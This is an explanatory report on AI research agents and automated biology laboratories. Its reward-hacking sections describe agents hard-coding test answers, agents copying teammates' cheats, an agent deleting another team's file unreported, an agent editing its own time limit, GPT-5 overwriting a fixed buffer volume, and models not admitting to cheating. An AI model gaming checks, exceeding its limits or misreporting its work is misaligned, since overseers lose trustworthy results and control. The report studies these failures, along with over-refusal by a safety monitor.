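*Reward hacking* means gaining a good score by a route that defeats the purpose of the task. One of the failed results in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* shows what this could look like in research. An agent reported a mean absolute error of zero as a successful test of its hypothesis. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between a model's predictions and the correct values:

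MAE = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − yᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the prediction for case i, yᵢ is the correct value and n is the number of cases. If the correct values are 2, 5 and 9 and the model predicts 3, 5 and 7, the absolute errors are 1, 0 and 2, so the MAE is 1. A lower MAE is normally better.

A mean absolute error (MAE) of exactly zero on real data is nearly always a warning sign. A program can get this score by reading the correct values and returning them as its predictions, but it then can't predict values it wasn't given. This would be reward hacking if the agent wrote the program that way to improve the score, and an ordinary bug if the agent mixed up two files. Either way, the result looks the same and the finding is false.

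This ambiguity makes reward hacking hard to measure. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) point out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both people and language models can misjudge an agent's work when reviewing it. Their benchmark builds known loopholes into programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents in total, on programming problems that nobody can complete honestly because one test is wrong. For example, the correct answer for some input might be 12 when the test expects 13, so a correct program fails. The instructions forbid special treatment of test inputs and require the agent to stop and explain if it can't complete the task. An agent that adds a line returning 13 for that input passes the test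 by cheating.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

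Agents could also start cheating without an example to copy. When one sentence in the instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Without that sentence and with an empty team record, 4 of 68 did. Telling a research agent exactly how its work will be scored may therefore make it more likely to cheat.

Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

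Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the experiment.

The template-free AI Scientist could spread a bad result even faster, because at the end of each stage it picks the best variant and builds the next stage on that variant's code. If a variant scores well because its program can read the correct answers, later variants could inherit the flaw without any agent deciding to cheat. The system repeats experiments with different random starting values, but this mainly guards against luck and would not expose a program that reads the answers, since it would get a perfect score every time.

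### Current rates across models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests that compares 20 models on how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further figures from the tracker's launch in December. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios.

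| Base model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little because the uncertainty is wide. The range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance, so the choice of base model matters a great deal.

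Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than Vaid's. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report. This is closer to The AI Scientist editing its time limit than to an agent faking a test result, because the agent reached its goal by ignoring a restriction.

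Even a low rate can add up. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of tasks and each task is independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is:

1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

This could be too high for real research, because many tasks offer no tempting shortcut. It could also be too low, because one accepted cheat may lead to others, as in Vaid's teams.

Neither test measures scientific work directly. All of Vaid's tasks are programming problems with one faulty test, and the researchers planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In a real study, the shortcut might be a convenient choice of data or a weak comparison method, and no rule may clearly forbid it. The e-fold experiment had both a coding error and a missing comparison, yet a test for cheating might have passed it because these were probably honest mistakes. The rates are best read as evidence of whether a model will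 break an explicit rule to finish a task, and a low rate doesn't mean that the model's research is sound.

Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. In these cybersecurity tests, five models did 475 runs each and tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of them, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Some of the models seem to have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

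### Accepted papers and checkable problems

A research agent has also produced a paper that satisfied expert reviewers. Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by the template-free AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored an average of 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to regardless of the outcome.

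The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and Lu and colleagues judged that none of their three papers was good enough for the main conference. People also selected the most promising work at each stage, partly by checking whether the code correctly implemented the idea, the step that went wrong in the e-fold experiment. Lu and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would still have produced the papers, though among a larger number and at a higher total cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to find them. The result is closer to Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in several attempts, than to evidence that the system is reliable.

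The successful papers at both ICLR and Agents4Science reported negative results, meaning that a method had not worked as hoped. The ICLR workshop specifically asked for such papers. An agent that can publish a failure has less reason to present it as a success. By contrast, the template-based system prompts the model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish a significant paper. Changing that prompt would be easy and seems worth testing.

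The Automated Reviewer's scores for the papers have risen as base models have improved, and they also rose when the agent could run more experiments for each paper. Agents have since produced stronger results in other fields. In 2026, they solved nearly all of Chandra and colleagues' unpublished physics calculations and repaired microscope tips for Cheng and colleagues.

These successes mostly involved tasks with a clear test of success. A program runs or crashes, a calculation gives the right value or doesn't, and a repaired tip produces a sharp image. The agent can try many approaches, discard the ones that fail and learn from the error messages. Machine-learning experiments suit this approach because they are easy to repeat and need no physical equipment. Of the four projects in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, the successful one also had the simplest experiments. It analysed model responses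 instead of training models, so the agents could recover from their mistakes.

But an agent that can try many approaches against an automatic check can also find the check's flaws. How much this matters depends on how closely the check matches the goal. When a computer verifies a mathematical proof, passing the check is very nearly the goal, provided the theorem is stated correctly. In machine learning, a high score on a dataset is only a sign that a method works, and an agent can get a high score by reading the answers.

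Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. For machine-learning research, this would mean keeping the final test data where the agent can't read them and having separate software calculate the score, which would expose a program that had copied its answers. Hidden tests wouldn't have caught the e-fold mistake, because that code ran properly and its numbers were real. Someone had to compare the code with the plan to see that three of the four planned settings and the k-fold comparison were missing.

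## GPT-5 and AutoDNA: language models directing biology laboratories

Biology experiments take longer to repeat than machine-learning experiments, and they depend on robots, fresh samples and people who look after both. Two teams have shown language models directing such experiments on a large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had improved a recipe for making protein. In November, *Nature* published a paper on AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents plan DNA experiments, write the code for the instruments and run it.

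GPT-5 decided what went into each reaction, but people had already chosen the protein and programmed the robots. AutoDNA's agents turn a request in everyday language into a complete experiment, so a safety check has to cover much more than it would for GPT-5.

### Making protein without living cells

Biologists who need a protein usually put DNA with the instructions for it into living cells and wait for the cells to grow. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break cells open and collect the liquid inside, called lysate, which contains the machinery for making proteins. They mix the lysate with DNA, an energy source, salts and the building blocks of proteins, and the mixture makes the protein.

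OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that good recipes are hard to find because the ingredients interact. A small change can matter, and it isn't always obvious whether it will help or hurt. Robots can test thousands of mixtures, but at that scale the ingredients become the main expense, so GPT-5's goal was to minimize the cost per gram of protein.

The test protein was an engineered jellyfish protein that glows green. A brighter well contains more protein, so an instrument could measure every recipe's yield by its brightness.

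### Six rounds at Ginkgo

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop with four stages:

1. GPT-5 designs plates of 384 wells. Each plate holds 78 recipes in four wells each, plus controls and reference samples.
2. Software checks each design against a set of rules.
3. Ginkgo's software converts the design into instructions for the robots, which dispense the liquids, keep the plate warm, usually for 20 hours, and measure the glow.
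4. GPT-5 receives the protein measurements, writes a notebook entry with its interpretation and designs the next plates.

In the first round, GPT-5 had no earlier results to work from. From the fourth round, it could also use the internet, a computer and data-analysis software. Over six months, the project tested about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates and produced almost 150,000 measurements. The six rounds account for 480 of those plates.

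GPT-5's notebook entries helped identify problems with the experiment. Early on, GPT-5 criticised the large differences between wells that should have been identical, where the typical spread was more than 40% of the average. Ginkgo's staff then changed several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the median spread fell to 17%. GPT-5 did better here than the agents in Ríos-García and colleagues' traces that made no use of odd results, though people had to find and fix the cause.

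### What a design had to pass

Before a robot moved, software checked that the plate had the right layout and controls, that each recipe appeared in enough wells, and that every reagent was in stock and within its permitted volumes. Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail.

They then chose among the designs that passed. In the first three rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored them. Its scores did not clearly predict which designs would work, and the results kept improving in the next two rounds, when the team used no scores. The Automated Reviewer of The AI Scientist was also a fairly weak filter, so language-model reviews seem a poor substitute for rule-based checks.

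For example, each reaction had to total 20 µL. Buffer took up 2 µL, DNA 2 µL and lysate 5 µL, which left 11 µL for everything else. If a design called for 12 µL of other reagents, the robot would have to add −1 µL of water to reach 20 µL, which is impossible.

GPT-5 did produce a design like this. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, GPT-5 tried to fit in as many new reagents as possible and set the water to a negative volume. Technicians saw the problem and ran the experiment anyway, at a slightly larger volume. Smith and colleagues describe what seems to be the same plate, but they say GPT-5 tried to overwrite the required 2 µL of buffer, and list the flaw among those they found after the run.

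This resembles The AI Scientist's edits to its own time limit, because in both cases the model changed a rule that was blocking its goal. The buffer volume was supposed to be fixed, but the software did not enforce this until the team updated the check. Slightly overfilling a well of glowing protein does no harm. But if the technicians noticed beforehand, the case also shows that a person can see an impossible instruction and still let the run go ahead.

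The other flawed plate came from a unit error in GPT-5's code, which converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Every well contained only the sugars glucose and ribose and made no protein. As with AutoLabs, software that required a unit with every number would guard against this.

Two flawed plates out of 480 is a good record for GPT-5 and the software check combined. The count doesn't measure how often GPT-5 itself made mistakes, because it leaves out designs that the check rejected and any flaws that nobody noticed.

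### Where the 40% saving came from

The cheapest recipe made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best earlier recipe. Its titre, the amount of protein per litre of reaction, was 3.04 grams, which is 27% more than the earlier 2.39. The two results are connected:

cost per gram = cost per litre of reaction ÷ titre

The earlier recipe cost $1,676 per litre, and the new one works out at about $1,283 ($422 per gram × 3.04 grams per litre), or 23% less. At the same titre, the cost per gram would also have fallen by only 23%. The rest of the saving per gram comes from the extra protein made per litre.

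GPT-5 was probably not responsible for all of the savings. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost, and the new recipe uses less of both. But Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' standard procedure, which put the same amounts of lysate and DNA into every well. The cost of the other ingredients, which GPT-5 did choose, fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. If both figures are for the recipes above, that drop accounts for only about $65 of the $393 saved per litre.

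Staff also improved the DNA and the lysate after the third round. Results jumped in the fourth round, but at the same time GPT-5 had gained internet access, analysis tools, more detailed data and a paper describing the earlier recipe. Smith and colleagues took their figures for the earlier recipe from that paper. Making the recipe again with Ginkgo's improved lysate would have shown more clearly how much GPT-5's choices added.

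The headline figures also come from small tubes that people filled by hand. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the reaction. The whole search used one protein. When the team tried one of the best recipes on 12 others, they could detect nine of them. The 40% improvement is real, but the whole laboratory produced it, including its staff.

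### AutoDNA's planning and hardware agents

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, describe the first version of AutoDNA, which has six agents. Four of them plan:

- The Experiment Planner writes the procedure and decides whether the results are good enough.
- The Literature Researcher looks for methods in published papers.
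- The Reagent Manager rules out procedures that need reagents the laboratory doesn't have.
- The Hypothesis Proposer suggests why a result was poor and what to change.

The other two handle the hardware. The Program Developer turns the procedure into code, and the Hardware Executor & Validator schedules the code, runs it and reports the results to the Experiment Planner. The version in *Nature* runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report.

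The Program Developer reads the instrument manuals and reduces each machine to a few simple commands, which Wu and colleagues call "atomic services", so it does not have to control each motor. A thermal cycler, for example, which heats and cools samples, has one command to set the temperature and one to start. The agent wrote code that ran a complete test when it had these commands, but only an outline that no instrument could carry out when it did not.

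In the largest demonstration, AutoDNA encoded a sentence in 78 short DNA strands, made the strands, sequenced them and recovered the original words. The first version used 25 instruments and took 9,365 steps over 163 hours. The *Nature* version took 11,382 steps over 203.5 hours, according to *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网).

The run shows that AutoDNA can keep many machines working together for days. These numbers are weaker evidence of the agents' judgement than they seem, because each step is one use of a simple command, such as starting a heater, and the agents reused a procedure for making DNA that they had worked out earlier.

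The earlier work on that procedure describes the agents' reasoning in more detail. The user had asked for the highest possible yield and, as a second priority, a short running time. Over several rounds, the agents changed the washing liquid and other conditions, and the average yield per added DNA letter rose from 93% to 98%. They then tried a shorter reaction, saw the yield fall slightly and stopped. The result was comparable to results published by human experts.

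### Running the code in a simulation first

AutoDNA runs new instrument code in a simulation before using it on real equipment. 新浪网 reports that the simulation tracks liquid volumes and checks instrument settings and container positions. In one experiment, the simulation showed that the code would measure a sample's fluorescence before the container was in the instrument.

A simplified version of that run shows how this works:

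1. The simulation starts with a container in a rack and an empty fluorometer, the instrument that measures fluorescence.
2. The code orders a transfer of 5 µL. The simulation subtracts 5 µL from the source and adds it to the container.
3. The code orders a measurement. The simulated fluorometer is still empty, so the simulation reports an error.
4. The agent adds a command to move the container and runs the simulation again.

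The faulty code was valid, and a real fluorometer might have run it without reporting an error. Wu and colleagues describe a similar mistake in their first version, where the code for a virus test left out a transfer and would have heated and measured empty wells. The Program Developer caught it by checking the code against the instrument descriptions. The mistake was important because the test counted a sample as positive only if it glowed brightly enough, so an empty well would probably have come out as negative.

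A simulation can catch only the problems its programmers modeled. Most of the errors in AutoDNA's strands were missing letters, which Wu and colleagues suspect occurred because the tiny magnetic beads holding the DNA had clumped together. A record of volumes and positions would not show clumping. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists other problems of this kind, including contamination, sample mix-ups and failures that produce no error message.

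A simulation that tracks only volumes would also accept a wrong concentration, such as the one that resulted when AutoLabs misread a stock solution. To reject the recipe, the software would need a record of what each bottle contained and what concentration the user had asked for.

### What still needed people

Wu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the DNA storage run needed no manual intervention except for refilling reagents. Later accounts describe more manual work. People replaced tubes and buffer solutions and added 108 pipette tips, according to VnExpress, and also cleared away waste.

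A laboratory could automate most of these chores, but repairs and interpretation are more significant. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people had to help with a few equipment failures during the *Nature* work and interpreted some of the results.

| | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | AutoDNA |
|---|---|---|
| What the models decided | Reagents and their amounts | Procedure, instrument code and schedule |
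| What people set up | Protein, DNA, lysate, reagent list and robot procedures | Instruments and reagents |
| Check before a run | Rules on layout, stock and volumes | Simulation of the code |
| What people did during the project | Loaded supplies, improved ingredients and retested the best recipes | Refilled supplies, dealt with equipment failures and interpreted some results |

The position paper *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* describes a similar division, in which agents have become good at long plans and structured workflows but still struggle with hands-on skill, unclear physical feedback and open-ended troubleshooting. Both demonstrations fit this pattern, but they used base models from 2025. The microscope agents that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2026 repaired damaged tips with little or no help, so the need for human troubleshooting is probably shrinking, at least on some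 instruments.

### Operational safety and biosecurity

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, wrote a commentary that *Nature* published with the AutoDNA paper. He sees value in simulating experiments before running them but warns, in a passage that Turner quotes, that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity". Operational safety means that an experiment runs as planned without damaging equipment or spoiling samples. Biosecurity means preventing people from using biological materials and knowledge to cause harm.

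Simulating instrument code helps only with operational safety. It can find an impossible step, such as measuring a container that isn't there, but it does not check whether the experiment should be done. Most laboratory work looks alike in code because it consists of steps such as moving liquid, holding a temperature and taking a reading. A harmless experiment and a dangerous one could use the same commands in the same order, and both would pass the simulation. A better simulation would also make a harmful experiment more likely to work.

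Zou therefore recommends screening proposed experiments before they run. The screen has to examine the request, the biological materials and the purpose, which the instrument code mostly leaves out. In AutoDNA, the screen would fit best before the Program Developer starts work, when the user's request and the reagent list are both available. A language model could do the first review if it recognised hazards reliably enough, with a qualified person deciding the doubtful cases.

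The screen must also avoid blocking useful work. In one demonstration, AutoDNA used a commercial kit to test samples for African swine fever virus, which causes a serious disease in pigs. A crude filter might reject a request for this test because it names a dangerous virus, even though detecting the virus helps control it.

Before GPT-5 began, Ginkgo's staff chose a harmless, widely used protein and made the DNA for it. GPT-5 could only combine reagents from an approved list, and when it suggested new ones, staff decided what to buy. The software's rules did not assess danger, but these limits gave GPT-5 little opportunity to turn the work into something dangerous. Restricting the task in advance is probably the simplest form of biosecurity, though it only suits a laboratory with a narrow purpose.

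AutoDNA's developers want to serve many users with different requests, and commercial laboratories are moving in the same direction. Scientific American reports that in March 2026 Ginkgo opened a service that lets researchers anywhere submit experiments to its robots, from $39 per run. Such laboratories run experiments chosen by outside users, so they can't rely on their own selection as a safeguard. Turner recommends screening, controls on who can use the system, and records of who authorised each experiment. He also wants evaluators to test the complete laboratory, including whether its screening stops prohibited experiments before they run, which a test of the base model alone would not show.

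### Are people still in the loop?

The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks raised a broader objection in *Nature*'s news report on AutoDNA: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." He argues that people can't keep track of what such a system is doing and need to stay involved.

People refilled the machines during the eight-day run, but this did not amount to supervising the experiment. Someone can add pipette tips without knowing what the agents are trying to do or whether it still makes sense. Ginkgo's staff had a more useful role because they examined the results between rounds and changed the experiment when something was wrong.

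Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, including steps that a person must explicitly authorise and ways to monitor and pause running experiments. These safeguards are good in principle, but "would need" suggests that they were not part of the demonstration.

AutoDNA carried out a step about every 64 seconds for more than eight days, so nobody could sensibly approve each one. Requiring authorisation before the first run, and again whenever the agents change the materials or the purpose of the experiment, would be more practical.

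The software would then have to distinguish those changes from routine ones. When one experiment needed a heater that another user's experiment had reserved, AutoDNA rewrote the code to use a thermal cycler instead. That swap probably doesn't need a new approval, since both machines can hold a sample at the same temperature. But the code that runs may not be the code a person approved, and other changes could matter more.

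Pausing an experiment safely requires more than stopping the robots, because a reaction in a warm tube continues after the robot arm stops and some samples spoil if left too long. Each stage would need a safe way to hold the samples, such as cooling them, and the laboratory would have to test these methods in advance.

### Cells, animals and novices

Neither demonstration involved experiments on living cells or animals. Ginkgo's staff grew bacteria to make the lysate, but GPT-5's reactions contained no live bacteria. AutoDNA worked with DNA and RNA, including DNA from a clinical sample in which it identified a cancer mutation. Living cells are harder to work with because they grow, change and need attention at particular times. An agent's success with DNA in a tube may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would manage a cell culture.

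Other researchers have begun using automated laboratories to study living cells. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast. It combines language models and automated reasoning with Eve, an older laboratory robot. Brewer's yeast, however, is one of the easiest organisms to grow safely.

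The demonstrations also did not measure what a novice could achieve with such a laboratory. Wu and colleagues present AutoDNA, which accepts requests in everyday language, as a service for people without expert training. But its developers chose the tasks and knew the equipment, and the paper does not estimate how much the system would help someone who didn't. Users who knew little chemistry produced less accurate procedures with AutoLabs than it produced on its own, which gives some reason to doubt that such systems would help novices much.

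This matters for biosecurity because practical skill is one of the barriers to dangerous work. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* concludes that agents lower barriers more for some people than for others, and that the near-term concern is groups that can combine agents with a well-equipped laboratory. A laboratory that outsiders can hire could increase the number of such groups, because they would no longer need to build their own.

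Researchers could study this safely by giving novices a difficult but harmless task. Some would have access to the automated laboratory, and others only to a chatbot and ordinary equipment. The difference in their success rates would show how much practical skill the laboratory can replace.

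## Tests of whether models recognise laboratory hazards

A language model has to recognise hazards before it can screen proposed experiments or run them safely. Researchers mostly test this with written questions, which are cheap and put nobody at risk. Models do fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but much worse when they have to spot the hazard themselves and plan around it.

### LabSafety Bench

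LabSafety Bench tests safety knowledge expected of laboratory staff. Its 765 multiple-choice questions follow the rules of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. It also has 404 laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended tasks, in which a model has to name the hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action.

The study tested nineteen models. GPT-4o had the best multiple-choice score, about 87%, but no model scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in a scenario. The results are fairly old. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2026, but the preprint was last updated in June 2025, according to *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a blog post about the study.

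In the study, letting a model look up safety documents before it answered often made its safety performance worse. The post highlights this result, which the study's abstract leaves out. The post's title suggests that the extra text can distract the model.

### How a model can know a rule and still break it

A multiple-choice question tells the model that there is something to find and lists the possible answers. A plan for an experiment does neither.

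*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in household bleach. The mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas, which is why cleaning products carry the same warning. Almost any current model would correctly answer a direct question about this hazard.

An agent asked to tidy the bench might include the step "empty the leftover acid into the waste container" in its plan. If the container already holds bleach, the plan breaks the rule, although neither the request nor the plan mentions bleach. A safe plan would include checking the container's contents first. The unsafe plan contains no false statement, so a reader could easily approve it.

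To apply the rule, the agent has to find out what the container holds, connect that to the rule, and change the plan. LabGuard makes these requirements explicit by turning written rules into software checks. Its version of the rule specifies the two substances, the actions covered (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check (the destination must not already hold an incompatible substance) and the response (block the action). In the laboratory, the agent has to discover the second substance, which is given in the direct question.

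The right action can also change during an experiment. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a laboratory agent whose software prevents a robotic arm from picking up a pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube. Picking up the meter is harmless once the arm has put the tube down. An agent that knows this rule must also keep track of what the arm is holding to apply it.

People fill many of these gaps without thinking about it. For example, a trained chemist can notice the signs that a reaction is about to overheat and step in. *Safe-SDL* argues that developers have to build this unwritten knowledge into a self-driving laboratory explicitly.

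### The same models, asked in two ways

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between how well models answer safety questions and how safely they plan. They set up 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, and recorded them with cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In a separate test, they had to list the unsafe factors, explain the danger and write a plan. The correct response was to stop and alert a person if the hazard was moderate, and to refuse the task if it was severe.

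| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Serious hazards underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 28.6% |

OpenAI's o3 had the best multiple-choice score in the main results, but it underestimated serious hazards far more often than GPT-4o did. Multiple-choice scores are therefore a poor way to rank models for laboratory use.

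The safety score needs some care, because it averages ten measures and some of them are strict. One is the overlap between the model's list of unsafe factors and the experts' list:

overlap = factors on both lists ÷ factors on either list

If the experts list three factors and the model lists five, two of which match, the model has found two of the experts' three factors. But the lists contain six different factors in total, so the overlap is only 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. GPT-5.2's results were similar. It found 70% of the experts' unsafe factors, but only 42% of the factors it listed were on the experts' list, and the overlap was 37%. Its low safety score therefore comes partly from extra warnings, some of which may have been sensible.

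The last column is more worrying, since extra warnings can't explain why a model treats a serious hazard as a minor one. The models' percentages suggest a set of about 70 tasks, and GPT-5.2 underestimated the hazard in about 23 of them. With so few tasks, the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be chance, but the difference between either model and the trained people is too large for that.

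Part of the problem is visual. Attention maps suggest that the models neglected transparent containers in favour of solid, high-contrast objects, which is a serious weakness in laboratories, where glassware is common. Sharper images helped. When Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from the prompts of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, safety performance also fell substantially. Both models could presumably still state the rules but applied them less when the prompt left them out.

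A language model also graded the plans, but leniently. It gave GPT-5.2's plans an average of 86.6% for being workable and safe, though only half of them matched the experts' plans. The trained people's plans averaged 88.4%, and 85.4% of them matched. A plan can differ from the experts' version and still be safe, so the match rate probably underestimates how many of GPT-5.2's plans were safe. Even so, a laboratory that used a similar model to approve plans would probably approve some unsafe ones.

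### Newer models and real laboratory records

In *LabOPBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 756 questions that experts wrote from real laboratory materials, such as photographs, spectra and instrument screens. The questions cover what state an experiment is in, what might have caused a problem and what to do next. Only some of them concern hazards, but an agent that misjudges the state of an experiment will struggle to keep it safe.

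Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 45.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 43.6%. The questions are hard and the marking is strict, so people also scored low. On a subset of 100 questions, five PhD-level participants averaged 45.9%, Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%. The best models were close to the PhD group here, while the models in LABSHIELD were far behind trained people. The newer models may explain some of that difference, but the tests are too different to say how much.

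Li and colleagues also swapped the images for ones from other experiments. The average score across eight models fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models were clearly using the images, but they still earned about half their original marks with the wrong ones. Some answers must have been plausible enough to earn marks whatever the image showed. In a safety test, advice such as "wear gloves and work in a fume hood" could also earn marks without the model noticing any hazard, since it is nearly always reasonable.

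Experts who reviewed the leading models' mistakes found that the models most often misread the evidence or made decisions that conflicted with it. A better camera might help with misreading, but it wouldn't help when a model identifies the problem and proceeds anyway.

### Tests in which the agent acts

None of these tests required a model to act. *Labference* (2026) separates choosing the right action from carrying it out. In one task, a robot has to bring the load on a scale to 200 grams. If the scale reads 150 grams, the robot should add 50. If the added weight misses the pan, the reading stays at 150 and the robot has to try again, regardless of the result it had planned for.

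A GPT-driven system chose the correct weight in all ten trials, but it was slow and completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. Some robot-control models instead chose the wrong weight but moved it successfully. The GPT-driven system would have scored full marks on a written test, which would not have detected the drops. Ten trials are too few to estimate a failure rate. A dropped weight is not much of a hazard, but a dropped bottle of solvent would be.

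Yang and colleagues tested safety more directly by running LabGuard's checks in a simulated laboratory. The rate of unsafe events was 39.5% when an untrained model translated the written rules into checks and 23.8% with their trained system, which is still high. The trained system reproduced the exact condition to check for only 23% of rules from unfamiliar sources. A mistranslated condition may not stop the action that the rule forbids, so moving a safety rule from a prompt into software helps only if the rule is translated correctly.

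### SafeScientist and SciSafetyBench

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeScientist*, built a research agent with four layers of monitoring:

- A prompt monitor checks the request and can reject it.
- A collaboration monitor follows the discussion between the system's agents and raises ethical and safety concerns.
- A tool-use monitor looks for unsafe settings when an agent calls a scientific tool.
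- An ethics reviewer checks the paper before the system releases it.

SciSafetyBench has 240 risky research tasks, ten for each combination of six scientific fields and four kinds of risk. The kinds of risk come from Tang and colleagues' 2024 preprint. In half of the tasks, the user has a harmful aim. A second part of the benchmark has 120 cases involving 30 simulated tools.

Zhu and colleagues report that SafeScientist improves safety by 35% without compromising research quality. The figure comes from 20 biology tasks, for which the systems did literature reviews and wrote papers but ran no experiments. GPT-4o rated each paper's safety on a scale that goes up to 5:

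| System | Requests refused | Safety | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 0% | 2.45 | 3.20 |
| SafeScientist without the prompt monitor | 0% | 3.30 | 3.40 |
| SafeScientist with the prompt monitor | 90% | 4.83 | 3.50 |

The 35% improvement is the rise from 2.45 to 3.30, which came from the version that refused nothing. This counts in SafeScientist's favour, because it made the papers safer without turning work away. However, the grader's instructions resembled those for SafeScientist's own ethics reviewer, so the system may have been revising its papers to suit the test.

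The 4.83 needs more caution. Every refusal automatically scored 5. With 18 refusals out of 20, the two remaining papers must have averaged about 3.3:

(20 × 4.83 − 18 × 5) ÷ 2 ≈ 3.3

This is the same as without the prompt monitor, so all of the extra gain came from refusals. The quality score also covers only those two papers, so it doesn't reflect the loss of the other 18, some of which probably came from users with no harmful aim. Because every task in SciSafetyBench is risky, the test doesn't show how often the monitor would refuse ordinary research.

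### Does refusing requests prevent accidents?

Like Zou's commentary on AutoDNA, *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* treats security against misuse as separate from safety. Refusals mainly serve security. They also prevent accidents in the work they block, but they do not reduce the risks of an experiment that the laboratory has good reason to run.

The tool cases in SciSafetyBench give the best evidence on whether models recognise laboratory hazards. When an instructor tried to push the agent towards unsafe practices, the tool-use monitor raised the share of safe tool calls from 5.8% to 47.5%. With an honest user, the share rose only from 43.3% to 50.0%, so half of the calls were still unsafe even with the monitor. If each figure covers all 120 cases, that rise is eight more safe calls, which could be due to chance.

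These results came from GPT-4o, and a current model would probably choose better settings. But the monitor helped far more against bad instructions than against the agent's own mistakes, which are the main concern in a permitted experiment. Fixed limits on temperature or pressure would guard against many of these mistakes better than a judgement about the user's intentions.

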